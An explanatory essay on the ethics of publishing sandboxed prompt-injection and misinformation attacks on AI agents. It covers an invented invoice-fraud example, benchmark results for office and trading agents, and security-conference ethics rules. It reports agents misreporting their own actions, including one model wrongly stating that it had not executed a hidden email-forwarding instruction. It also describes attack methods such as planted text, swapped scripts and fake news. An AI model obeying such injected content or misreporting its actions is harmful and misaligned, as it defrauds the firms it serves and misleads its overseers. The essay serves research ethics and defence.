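# The Ethics of Publishing Attacks on AI Agents Tested Only in Sandboxes

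## What is a sandboxed attack study, and what does its ethics statement claim?

A sandboxed attack study is a security experiment on an AI agent in a simulated workplace. Researchers give the agent a job that a bank or law firm might give it, hide malicious content in the material it has to read, and record whether it does what an attacker would want. The client and the money are invented. The researchers then publish the attack, often with code, so that others can find and fix the same weakness. Their papers usually include a short ethics statement, in which they tend to justify the work by noting that the experiment affected no real system or person. People disagree about whether that is enough to justify publication.

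### Agents and injected text

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, files or payment interfaces. An agent that misreads an invoice may pay it, whereas a chatbot would only produce a wrong sentence. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, such as a bank, and is often not the company that develops the model. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before an adversary does.

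Most of these studies use prompt injection, which is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the agent. In the indirect form, the text sits in material that the agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a supplier's invoice. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, a red-teaming system from Microsoft Research, trace the weakness to the way retrieval and tool use mix trusted instructions with untrusted data. The model receives both as text and has to distinguish instructions to follow from information to use. A rule to ignore every instruction found in a document would not solve this, because outside material may contain instructions that the agent needs to finish the job, as Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon point out in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026).

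An attacker can also do without instructions. Information injection is false content, such as fake news, that misleads an agent's judgement without telling it what to do. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, took genuine financial news, made small edits to things like a figure or the stated cause of an event, and put the results among the articles that a trading agent consults. (They also altered the agent's own prompt to induce biases such as overconfidence, so theirs is not a pure case.)

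The boundary between prompt injection and information injection is not settled. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon draw it by the source's authority, regardless of wording. In one of their cases, a user tells an agent to settle a refund dispute by the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. The buyer has no authority over the amount, so the false claim counts as prompt injection even if it contains no command. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a lie about the damage would be ordinary misinformation. For most ethical questions, it is enough to use the simpler distinction, in which prompt injection carries instructions and information injection carries falsehoods.

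### What the sandbox replaces

A sandbox is an isolated test environment with simulated tools and accounts, so that actions should have no effect outside it. Researchers fill it with synthetic data, invented records that stand in for those of real clients or users. *AgentDojo* (2024), an early and much-used example, has four environments: an office workspace, a Slack messaging system, a travel agency and an e-banking service. Each starts with dummy data and stores the changes the agent makes. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) counts only 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals in the banking environment.

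Newer sandboxes look more like an office. In *APEX-Harm*, Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on investment banking, legal and consulting work, with 115 to 328 files per task and simulated email, chat and calendars for partners, associates and analysts. The Microsoft sandbox is simpler. Its file system, mailbox, databases and web connections are mock tools that record each call and return a fixed answer, so an email "sent" there is logged but never delivered. There is no real user either, since the requests come from the researchers' list of tasks.

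The model in a sandboxed study is usually real, and researchers often access it through a provider's ordinary commercial interface, as in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The data can also be real, as in Liu and colleagues' simulated market, which uses real Bitcoin prices from March and April 2023 and real news.

Isolation also comes in degrees. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, classifies it along three axes: tooling (which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code), host (whether it can escape into the machine that runs it) and network (which outside systems it can reach). A sandbox may be strict on one axis and looser on another. In *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), controlled tools handled every action that changed the state of the scenario, but the software running the agent had network access. If an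 agent under test acts on systems outside its test environment, that is a containment failure.

### An invented study from start to finish

Suppose researchers want to know whether a fraudster could get a payment out of an accounts agent. They make up a joinery firm with £60,000 in the bank, a list of approved suppliers and a folder of forty invoices. They give the agent four tools for listing files, opening a file, looking up a supplier and making a payment. None of the tools connects to a real bank. The payment tool lowers the firm's balance in one table and adds a row to another, the simulated ledger.

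The task is to review the month's invoices, pay those that match an order and report the rest. The researchers first run it without an attack to check that the agent can do the work. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon ran the same kind of check on their own cases.

The researchers then add the attack, a document that looks like a note from a supplier requesting payment of £4,800 to an account that is not on the approved list. The exact text of the note is the payload, meaning the text, file or script that makes an attack work. The researchers must also specify what the imagined attacker knows and can do. Here the attacker can put one document in the folder but cannot see the user's request or change any other file. This resembles the attacker in the Amazon benchmark, a vendor or buyer with a legitimate role who knows roughly how the workplace operates but not what the user has asked for.

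The agent lists the folder and starts opening invoices. It may find the note, and if it does, it may or may not make the payment. When the run ends, a program compares the ledger with the copy from before the run. The attack counts as successful if a new row shows £4,800 going to the attacker's account, regardless of what the agent reports having done.

Published benchmarks work in a similar way. *AgentDojo* gives each attacker goal a "security function", code that checks whether the goal was met. It also checks whether the agent did the user's task. One of its banking tasks, listed in *AutoDojo* (2026), is to pay a bill from a text file. The check for this task, whose code *PEAR* (2025) reproduces, searches the simulated account's transactions for a payment of the right amount to the right recipient. The user-task and security checks are separate because an agent can pay every genuine invoice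 correctly and also pay the fraudster.

Success is harder to detect for some goals. If the attacker wants the gist of a confidential valuation, a program that looks for an exact string may miss a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues used fixed rules for 94% of their safety checks and a second language model for checks that depended on the meaning of a text.

An agent may behave differently each time, so the researchers repeat the run, say 200 times. Suppose it opens the planted note in 160 runs and makes the payment in 48. Then:

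- attack success rate = 48 / 200 = 24%
- exposure rate = 160 / 200 = 80%
- success among exposed runs = 48 / 160 = 30%

The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the attacker's goal is reached, and it is the figure that usually appears in an abstract. The rate alone doesn't distinguish an agent that resisted the note from one that never opened it, so Yang and colleagues also report exposure. The rate's precision depends on the number of runs. If the 200 runs are independent, the 24% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Yang and colleagues ran each combination of model and attack once, with 30 tasks in each attack category, so a single task changes a category's rate by more than three points.

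Studies can define a successful attack differently. Liu and colleagues count any trading decision that differs from the one the agent made on clean news, even if the change earned money. A 24% success rate in their study would therefore describe quite different events from a 24% rate in the invoice study.

Nobody has lost £4,800 by the end of the study. The researchers have a success rate, a description of how they measured it, a note that worked 48 times, and code that could test other notes.

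### The usual ethics statement

The write-up then includes a paragraph or two on ethics, usually near the end. For example, Yang and colleagues state that their experiments use "no real client information or live external targets". Liu and colleagues say theirs were conducted "strictly for research purposes in simulated markets". Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft write that their mock tools "cannot affect real systems". Such statements contain up to four claims.

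All three papers state that they attacked no live target, which is the most uniform claim in the genre. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) also states that its experiments involved no live user accounts, production systems or real services.

Yang and colleagues state that they used no real personal data and that the credentials and one-time passwords in their simulated offices are synthetic. The other two ethics statements do not address personal data, so readers can only infer whether any was used from the set-ups, which involve market prices and published news in one study and mock tools in the other.

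All three papers also state a **defensive purpose**. Yang and colleagues present their attacks "to support measurement and mitigation", and the Microsoft team intends its system for safety assessment before and during deployment. Liu and colleagues want to inform safer design and "strongly discourage" use of their methods in live trading or real financial communication. This claim often comes with an admission of dual use, where the same knowledge or tool is useful for both defence and attack. Yang and colleagues concede that detailed attack files could help someone attack a deployed agent, and Liu and colleagues concede that similar techniques could support market manipulation.

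The three papers differ on whether to limit what they release. Yang and colleagues promise to leave live credentials and external targets out of the released files, to document the capabilities they assumed for the attacker, and to describe the intended defensive use. Liu and colleagues promise no restriction on release. The Microsoft ethics statement doesn't either, and the reproducibility statement that follows it announces the release of the system's risk taxonomy and its banks of test cases.

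### Running, publishing and releasing

These claims address different questions, because a sandboxed attack study involves three acts that each need a justification. In the invoice study, the researchers first run the agent against the planted note. They then publish a paper reporting that a note of this type, placed in a supplier folder, leads the agent to make a payment in 24% of runs. They may also release the note itself, the code that plants it, or full transcripts of the runs. They could stop after any of these steps.

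| Claim in the statement | Running the experiment | Publishing the method | Releasing payloads or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No live target | Bears directly: the test moved no real money and reached no real mailbox | No direct bearing | No direct bearing |
| No real personal data | Bears on the people whose records the agent would have read | Bears on any excerpts the paper prints | Bears on datasets and transcripts |
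| Defensive purpose | A reason to do the test | A reason to tell others | A reason to let others repeat it |
| Limited release | No bearing | Bears on how much detail the paper prints | Bears directly: it settles what outsiders receive |

A study can test live services and still restrict what it releases. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) covers injections that wait for a trigger, and its experiments included commercial production services, accessed through test accounts that the researchers created. The paper therefore cannot defend the experiment on the grounds that it had no live target. Its defence is that the researchers used only their own accounts and disrupted nobody. The preprint gives aggregate figures, while the dataset and all product-specific details stay private until every affected vendor has had notice and time for a fix. Reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it,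 before making it public on an agreed schedule, is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The paper also offers its attack generator to vetted researchers on request. This makes it a case of tiered release, where findings are open but access to payloads, code or full transcripts is limited.

For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers collected hidden text aimed at coding agents from GitHub, the code-hosting site, and tested its effect offline with mock tools. They then released the live payloads as found, with a warning never to feed them to an agent that can act. They argue that developers could not otherwise test their systems against real-world inputs, and do not base this argument on the offline test. The argument is part of their stakeholder analysis, a written account of who may gain or lose from doing and from publishing a study. The analysis covers the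 platform, the targeted projects, individuals and agent developers. In it, the researchers also explain that the released dataset contains no GitHub usernames and uses placeholders instead of credentials.

Other statements separate the safety of the experiments from the case for release within a few lines. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* cites its sandbox as the reason the research did no tangible harm, then defends release because organisations need ways to audit their agents and the attack methods are already in the public literature. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, separates the two less clearly. Its statement opens by weighing the risk of releasing a catalogue of working attacks against the benefit, and it also gives the sandbox as a way "to limit residual risk". But the sandbox limits only what can go wrong during the runs,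 not what someone could do with the catalogue after downloading it.

Publishing a paper can also release the attack it describes. Liu and colleagues' appendix includes many of the prompt templates that generate their misinformation, and the Microsoft team prints the templates that produce its test attacks. If the invoice researchers quote their planted note in full, they have released the payload even if they share no code.

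## What have sandboxed attacks on finance and law agents found?

In the invoice study, the planted note resulted in a payment to the fraudster in 24% of runs. Attack success rates in published studies of professional agents range from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model. Much of this variation comes from how the malicious content reaches the agent, and some comes from what the researchers count as success.

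### Office agents and the scripts they run

Yang and colleagues built the 180 attack instances in APEX-Harm from 15 tasks, five each from investment banking, law and management consulting. They ran every instance on 12 models. Their attacker is an insider who can write to the shared folders but knows at most a few keywords from the user's request and has no access to the user's mailbox. The attacker therefore needs the agent, which has the full request and access to the mailbox. The 24 attacker goals include forwarding a one-time password, emailing out a task file and copying a client's credit score into a folder the attacker can open.

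The attacks fall into six categories. "Planted text" is an ordinary indirect prompt injection in a document, email, chat message or calendar entry. In a "planted script" attack, the attacker leaves a program in the workspace, along with a text file instructing the agent to run it. In the two "live" categories, a background program watches which files the agent opens and carries out the same kinds of attack while the agent is working. In the last two categories, the user asks the agent to run a script without knowing that the attacker has replaced or supplied it.

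| Model | Planted text | Planted script | Live text | Live script | Swapped script | Supplied script | All 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 7% | 3% | 3% | 13% / 7% | 13% / 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% | 80% / 60% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 80% | 80% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% / 40% | 87% / 73% | 67% | 33% |
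| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% | 30% | 13% | 0% / 13% | 100% / 100% | 97% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37% | 33% | 17% | 40% / 20% | 93% / 87% | 67% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 43% | 30% | 23% | 33% / 40% | 67% / 80% | 73% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27% | 20% | 37% | 40% / 53% | 80% / 80% | 73% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 50% | 17% | 27% / 33% | 100% / 100% | 100% | 52% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 67% | 37% | 37% | 20% / 33% | 93% / 87% | 83% | 57% |
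| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 63% | 33% | 13% / 27% | 100% / 100% | 100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50% | 67% | 27% | 27% / 33% | 100% / 93% | 80% | 58% |
| Average | 23% | 29% | 17% | 20% / 25% | 84% / 81% | 73% | 41% |

Cells with two figures show two variants. For live scripts, the second figure is for runs in which the user had allowed the agent to follow instructions found in files. For swapped scripts, the first figure is for programs that can do harm immediately, and the second is for programs that request information from the agent beforehand.

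The rates jump in the last two attack columns because the user told the agent to run the program. GPT-6 Astra never carried out an attack that reached it through the workspace alone, but it carried out 80% to 100% of those that arrived as a script its user had pointed to. Resistance to prompt injection evidently doesn't protect a model from a tampered tool. Only Opus 5's rates stayed low in every column.

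Some of the low rates are also partly due to luck or settings. Astra read the live text in only 17% of runs, while Opus 5 read it in 77%, so Astra's 0% attack success rate there is weaker evidence of resistance than Opus 5's 3%. GPT-5.6 Luna read the text in 13% of runs and the attack success rate was also 13%, which suggests that Luna followed the injection whenever it read it. Yang and colleagues also set reasoning to the maximum for the two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but to low for Astra and Luna, so the order of the models in the table partly reflects these settings.

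Agents carried out the attack less often when they could read the supplied script before running it. Kimi K3 carried it out in 40% of cases when the script was readable source code and in 80% or more when it came in a compiled format, though there were only five cases per format. In one legal task, Astra tried to read a compiled program, got a decoding error and ran it anyway.

The most important finding for deployers is that an agent can deliver correct work while also doing something nobody authorised. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average score for its work, 0.877 out of 1, but carried out a third of the attacks. In a legal task about which court had jurisdiction over a tariff dispute, Opus 5 ran the script that its user had named. The script posted the attacker's link in the firm's chat and printed a message that it was unavailable. Opus concluded that the script had done nothing and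 completed the analysis with full marks, so a lawyer checking the analysis would have found nothing wrong with it.

The agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. In another task, Sonnet 5 ran a script, read its code some steps later and warned the user that the script contained a hidden instruction to forward an email. It then stated that it had not executed that part, but the simulated mailbox contained the forwarded email.

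Attacks on several models also succeeded much more often when the goal was to share information within the firm than when it was to send it outside. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, planted instructions to send information outside the firm succeeded in 1 of 14 cases, while instructions to put it in a shared folder or calendar succeeded in 15 of 16. The model's recorded reasoning described the internal copy as harmless, but it would be harmful in a law firm or bank, where staff on one matter are often not allowed to see the files of another.

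The samples are small. An attack with a true success rate of 10% would still produce a zero in the planted-text column about 4% of the time, even if the 30 attempts were independent. The main results also pool the three professions, so they provide little evidence about law agents in particular. The legal part is based on five underlying tasks.

Yang and colleagues describe a code repository with the benchmark configurations, the evaluation code and a record of model versions and settings. Their appendix includes some of the templates that generate attack text, along with excerpts from successful runs. Their promised limits on release do not cover this material.

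### Copies of real services

APEX-Harm's attacks mostly follow fixed templates, whereas a determined attacker would try again after a failure. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates these retries. It includes working copies of more than 50 services, such as Gmail, Slack, PayPal and the brokerage Robinhood, across 14 domains. The copies have the same screens and tool interfaces as the real services, and researchers can reset each one to any chosen state to replay an attack exactly.

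The attacker in DTap is an agent. It chooses where to put malicious content and how to word it, checks in the simulated service whether the attack worked (for example, whether the money moved), and revises the attack if it didn't. The team tuned the attacks against a stand-in agent, had people review them, and then ran them on other agents. The resulting benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks, some indirect and some direct. In the direct ones, the user is the attacker.

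Chen and colleagues compared agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. Indirect attacks succeeded most often against Google's ADK, at a rate of 55.7%. The highest success rate for direct attacks was 59.6%, against the OpenClaw framework running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Code had the lowest rate, at a little over 25%. Each rate also depends on the model the framework runs, so these figures don't isolate the framework's effect.

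Attacks succeeded less often in environments that handle payments, such as PayPal, online shopping and travel booking, than in email, WhatsApp and calendars. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the sensitivity of payments, and observed that agents often ignored even obvious injections there. This is only partly reassuring, because an attack can start in one service and end in another. In one of their examples, several entries spread across email, a document and a calendar each looked harmless but together led the agent to send money to the attacker through PayPal.

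The researchers also saw agents built with ADK or OpenAI's Agents SDK carry out a harmful action and then refuse it. They think this probably happens because these frameworks let a model issue several tool calls in one batch, before it has reasoned about each one. Similarly, in APEX-Harm, Opus 5 ran a suspicious script and inspected its code in the same step. Grading only the final message would count both cases as refusals.

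The platform took 17 specialists 20 months and more than 16,000 hours, plus $120,000 in model fees. Chen and colleagues have made it open source, and their paper outlines five severe attacks step by step.

### Why false news beat injected instructions

The attacks so far mostly try to make an agent do something outside its job. A trading agent is easier to attack with false information, since its job is to act on what it reads. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same agent. False information changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs, while injected instructions did so in 14%.

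The agent is only 130 lines of code around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each of 15 US stocks, it receives prices, technical indicators and news, and answers with buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. The hypothetical attacker can only post in public. Wang and Saxena first recorded the agent's decision on clean news, then added one malicious item and asked again. Like Liu and colleagues, they counted any change in the action or the number of shares as a success. The malicious item contained false information in 3,750 tests and instructions in 3,000. To check that the agent's decisions weren't varying at random, they also repeated the clean question 150 times, and the decision never changed.

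They attribute the gap to the agent's standing orders, which tell it to follow trends and take news into account. When an injected command tells the agent to drop those orders, it usually keeps following them. But when it reads a false report that a chief executive has been arrested, following its orders leads it to treat the report as evidence that the price will fall, and to sell. In line with this explanation, false reports of specific events worked best, succeeding 79% of the time, compared with 51% for vague claims about market mood. The most successful type of injected command, which claimed authority over the agent's role, succeeded 23% of the time.

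The 14% comes from fixed, fairly crude instructions against an agent with no tools. One of the four types tried to misuse tools, so it could not work as intended, and excluding it raises the figure to 16%. In APEX-Harm, where planted text gave a plausible workplace reason for each request, GLM 5.3 Flash obeyed in 67% of cases. The trading result therefore shows that an agent with a narrow job can resist crude commands, but it is not evidence that prompt injection is a minor problem.

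The 62% also needs care, because this definition of a successful attack would include an agent that sensibly sold on a true report of fraud. The rate therefore partly measures responsiveness to news, which is the reason for having such an agent.

When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording from a false arrest report, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. The test used only one stock and five runs per wording. The weakness is hard to remove because genuine breaking news also names sources and uses urgent wording, so a filter that looked only at the text would have to block true reports along with false ones. Wang and Saxena argue that a defence needs either outside evidence, such as confirmation from an independent source, or a limit on the effect of any one unconfirmed item.

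The attack's success also depended on what the agent had been about to do. A fake panel of technical indicators changed its decision in 91% of runs when it had been about to hold, but in only 12% when it had been about to buy and the real indicators supported buying.

Using larger models only partly reduced the attacks' success. On the five attacks that Wang and Saxena repeated across models, the success rate fell from 65% with GPT-4o-mini to 44% with GPT-4o and 45% with GPT-5, which was more than a year old by then. Most of these tests were also easier for the model because the false item was labelled as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision on labelled items, but it did so 46% of the time when the researchers removed the label and put the same items at the top of the feed as ordinary headlines.

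Splitting the work among several agents helped defend against the attack in one arrangement but not in another. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 9% when three analysts reported to an aggregator, which then briefed the trader. It was still 74% when the three analysts debated before the trader decided, apparently because the debate led them to agree on one false story.

An attack can change an agent's trades without losing it money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, with the agent trading on $10,000 of its own capital and $10,000 of credit. A sustained campaign of falsely optimistic posts left the agent $1,309 better off on average than clean news did, and more than half of that came from a single stock. A campaign of bad news cost it $309. The attacker controlled which way the agent traded, but whether those trades lost money depended on how prices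 moved. To profit, the attacker would also need money and a brokerage account, which the study assumes they lack.

The paper includes the agent's prompt, a procedure for choosing an attack, and one of its 62 attack templates for each of the five techniques and seven types of event. Wang and Saxena defend this by saying that anyone who can post publicly could already carry out such attacks, and that they kept the material generic and did not tune it to particular models.

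### Measuring the loss in money

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, measured returns instead of changed decisions. They gave each agent $5,000 and replayed one October's prices for about 100 large US stocks, without trading fees. One agent, which chose its own tools and steps, earned 7.81% with no news and 11.59% with genuine news. Adding fabricated stories to the feed cut its return to 5.26%, less than half of what it earned with genuine news.

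In the same figures, most of the dangerous concentration in the agent's portfolio came from giving it a news feed at all, whether the news was genuine or fake. The largest share it put into one stock was 39% without news, 80% with genuine news and 77% with fake news.

A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and trade, earned 5.83% under the same attack and never put more than 19% into one stock. Yan and colleagues suggest that the fixed sequence limited the damage. This is plausible, but their results table doesn't include a run of that agent without the attack, so it is unclear how much the attack affected its return.

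TradeTrap also covers attacks that a member of the public could not carry out, such as falsifying the agent's stored record of its positions or replacing the service that supplies its prices. These attacks require access to the operator's systems or tools, so their success would be weak evidence about the risk from a social media post. TradeTrap's code is public on GitHub.

AutoRedTrader, the Bitcoin study by Liu and colleagues, more closely resembles *Fake News, Real Crashes*. Its attacker sees how the trading agent responds and revises the misinformation accordingly, which should be an advantage. Yet Wang and Saxena report its success rate as 26.67%, less than half of theirs. The most likely reason is that Wang and Saxena invented whole events of the kind that move share prices, instead of editing genuine articles. The agents and markets also differ, so comparing the two rates can't show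 which method is more dangerous. The two studies are similar in what they release, since both print attack templates.

### From one agent to a market

All of these studies measure what happens to one agent or its owner. If many agents read the same headline and react the same way, people who have never used an agent could lose money too. Wang and Saxena took up this possibility in another paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and then checked the code of the seven whose developers had released it.

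None of the seven had a stop-loss (an automatic sale once losses reach a set level) or a limit on position size outside the language model, so if a false story misled the model, no independent rule would cap the loss. Two ran code written by the model on the host computer without a sandbox. However, none of the seven could place an order as released, so the missing limits matter only once somebody connects the code to a broker. The ratings also depend on whether one examines the papers or the code, as the two sets of ratings matched in 39 of 63 cases.

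For the second part, Wang and Saxena tested how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, would trade a single holding. All three sold everything after reading one fake headline. They also did so after reading a real hoax, the false press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. These models are newer than those in the news study but showed the same weakness.

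The researchers then used the decisions they had measured to control hundreds of traders in a simulated market. With 400 traders, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each trader sold its whole holding in one order and the orders arrived at nearly the same time. Even without an attacker, adding 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a simulated crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

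The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. Automatic freezes and firm loss limits outside the model removed both effects. The size of the crash depends on assuming that the agents see the same headline and respond almost identically. A market with more varied traders would have more buyers when the agents sell. Evidence from deployment is needed to determine whether real trading agents are that uniform.

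The appendix contains the ratings codebook, which others could use to assess more designs. The paper also names projects whose code falls short. For example, QuantAgent's code, which anyone can download, lacks the risk-management agent its developers describe.

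## What do research-ethics rules require, and do papers comply?

Most of the teams in the previous section published attack templates, code or both. The rules most relevant to that choice come from security conferences, because they can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The conferences with the most detailed rules ask authors to justify publication separately from the experiment, so using a harmless sandbox meets only part of the requirements. Audits of published papers suggest that authors usually explain how they kept the experiment safe, but much less often explain how they addressed misuse of the result.

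### The Menlo Report

Most of the conference rules refer to the Menlo Report, a set of ethical guidelines for research on computers and networks that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the Belmont Report, a guide to medical research from the 1970s, and has four principles:

- Respect for persons: researchers obtain informed consent and protect vulnerable people.
- Beneficence: they weigh the risks of the work against its benefits, reduce the risks and keep personal information confidential.
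- Justice: they treat people fairly, without putting the burden of the research on groups that are already disadvantaged.
- Respect for law and public interest: they comply with the law, including data protection law.

The Menlo Report is concerned with everyone the research might affect, including people who never agreed to take part, as Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) explain in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*. The experiment in the invoice study from the first section would easily meet all four principles, since it involves no real people or firms. But beneficence also covers a real joinery firm that loses money to someone who copied the planted note from the paper.

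The department has since archived the Menlo Report without replacing it, according to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*. Conferences still cite it, although they were slow to start. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS) and found no mention of it before 2022. Researchers they interviewed considered the report hard to act on and too focused on the problems of its time.

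### What USENIX asked for in 2026

USENIX, the association behind one of those four conferences, set the most detailed requirement for its 2026 meeting. Every submission needed an appendix of up to one page headed "Ethical Considerations". The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named. Authors had to include a stakeholder analysis or justify a different approach.

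Authors begin the analysis by listing everyone the work might affect, including companies, society and the research team. For each, they describe the effects of the research procedures and then of publication, both now and in the future. The invoice researchers' list would include the company that develops the model, firms that let similar agents pay their bills, those firms' suppliers, and the researchers. Running the test affects hardly any of them, but publishing the note could affect them all.

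Authors then set out the impacts and state which ethical principles they considered, with the Menlo Report's four as a starting point. They look for tangible harm, such as financial loss, and for violations of rights that cause no tangible harm, such as studying data that people expected to stay private. The experiment violates nobody's privacy because the invoices are invented. The financial loss would come later, if a fraudster used the note against a real firm.

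To address mitigations, authors describe what they did to reduce each harm and which harms remain. The researchers in the invoice case could describe the note without quoting it, and tell the model's developer about the weakness before publishing. They would still have to admit that a skilled reader could write a similar note from the description.

Finally, authors explain why they decided to do the research and to publish it. The invoice researchers could easily defend the test, since nobody could lose money. To defend publication, they would have to argue that it helps firms more than it helps fraudsters, which depends on conditions outside the sandbox. USENIX also tells authors and reviewers that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish finished research.

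The usual ethics statement would meet only part of this requirement. Liu and colleagues, for example, acknowledged the risk of market manipulation. Under the 2026 rules, they would also have had to say what they did to prevent it, or list it as an unmitigated harm and explain why they published anyway.

Under USENIX's rules, authors also may not assume that an ethics analysis from similar past work applies to theirs, because the balance of benefit and harm can change as knowledge and technology change. They should not make a decision first and then look for an argument to support it. They must also report any vulnerability to those responsible before submitting the paper, unless they can give convincing reasons for waiting.

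The same call for papers required authors to share the code and data needed to evaluate their paper when they submitted it, and to keep that material public as a condition of acceptance. But USENIX allowed authors to hold back attack methods until defences were in place, provided they explained this in a separate "Open Science" appendix.

These rules have already changed. The 2025 conference was the first to require an ethics section, although USENIX did not then require authors to follow its guidelines precisely. Hantke and colleagues report that more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle were rejected, mainly because they lacked the section. For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional, though "strongly encouraged". Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper, and can ask for more information or reject the paper. USENIX expects most established kinds of research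 to need little ethical analysis, and wants to reserve the effort for new or substantial risks.

The "Open Science" appendix remains compulsory, so anyone submitting an attack on an agent to the 2027 conference must explain why they withheld the code if they do so, but is only encouraged to explain why releasing it is acceptable. This could favour release, especially when a sandboxed study looks routine because the experiment was harmless.

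### Other conferences and machine-learning checklists

The other security conferences ask for less. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compared the 2026 rules of six of them, including EuroS&P (the European counterpart of IEEE S&P) and AsiaCCS (the Asian counterpart of CCS). In the table, "conditional" means that the conference encourages the item or requires it only in some cases.

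| What authors must provide | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titled ethics section | Required | Required | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Stakeholder analysis | Required | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Analysis of benefit and harm | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | – |
| Mitigations | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
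| Discussion of dual use | Conditional | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Review by an ethics board | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, but none requires every author to discuss dual use, which is the main ethical problem with publishing an attack. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance on ethics.

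CCS refers authors to the USENIX rules for details, but only if their paper raises ethical concerns. Its examples of such concerns, which Koch, Hartung and colleagues quote in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, are human subjects, user data and the analysis of real-world vulnerabilities. Authors are left to decide whether what they found is a "real-world vulnerability". A team that attacked a simulated office full of synthetic data could easily decide that none of the examples applies, though its case for ruling out the last one would be weak if the sandbox used a commercial model that real firms also use.

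Machine-learning researchers are more used to checklists. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has one for papers, and several of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted security conferences to adopt something similar, with standard questions and space for explanation. A checklist would make it harder to forget the ethics section or have a paper rejected over the section's title. But researchers who tested an attack only in a sandbox can truthfully answer "no" to questions about participants and personal data, so a checklist could also make it easier for them to avoid considering what readers could do with the attack. Only a question about publication would make them consider it.

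Conferences also have limited control over what becomes public. USENIX allows authors to post a preprint while their paper is under review, so an attack can be online before any reviewer has considered whether it should be. A rejected team can also submit the paper elsewhere. Two of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed thought this mattered little because such papers have little academic impact, but a fraudster could still find and use the attack.

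### Why institutional review rarely covers these studies

Universities have their own ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. Government-funded research on human subjects there needs IRB approval, and universities generally require it for other human-subjects research too. These boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study. The invoice study has no participants and uses no personal data, so a board could correctly decline to review it under its own rules.

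Publication can still affect people whom the board had no reason to consider. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), which helps authors meet the USENIX requirement, lists giving malicious actors tools, methods or knowledge of vulnerabilities among the possible harms of research. The victims would have no connection to the study. They might be clients of a bank, harmed a year after the experiment ended.

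USENIX warns authors that IRBs are not expected to understand computer security research well, and it does not accept IRB approval as a substitute for ethical analysis. Ethics review varies outside the United States. Kohno and colleagues write that European institutions may discuss the civilian and military uses of research, but often have no formal ethics review of research ideas and leave the decisions to the researchers.

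Boards can also miss people who are directly involved. University of Minnesota researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, to see whether the flaws would get through. They didn't ask the maintainers who had to review the code. When conference reviewers told the team to consult its IRB, the board decided the work was not human-subjects research. IEEE S&P accepted the paper for 2021, and the authors withdrew it after an outcry. A board that can overlook people who are unknowingly part of an experiment is even less likely to consider people whom only the publication could affect.

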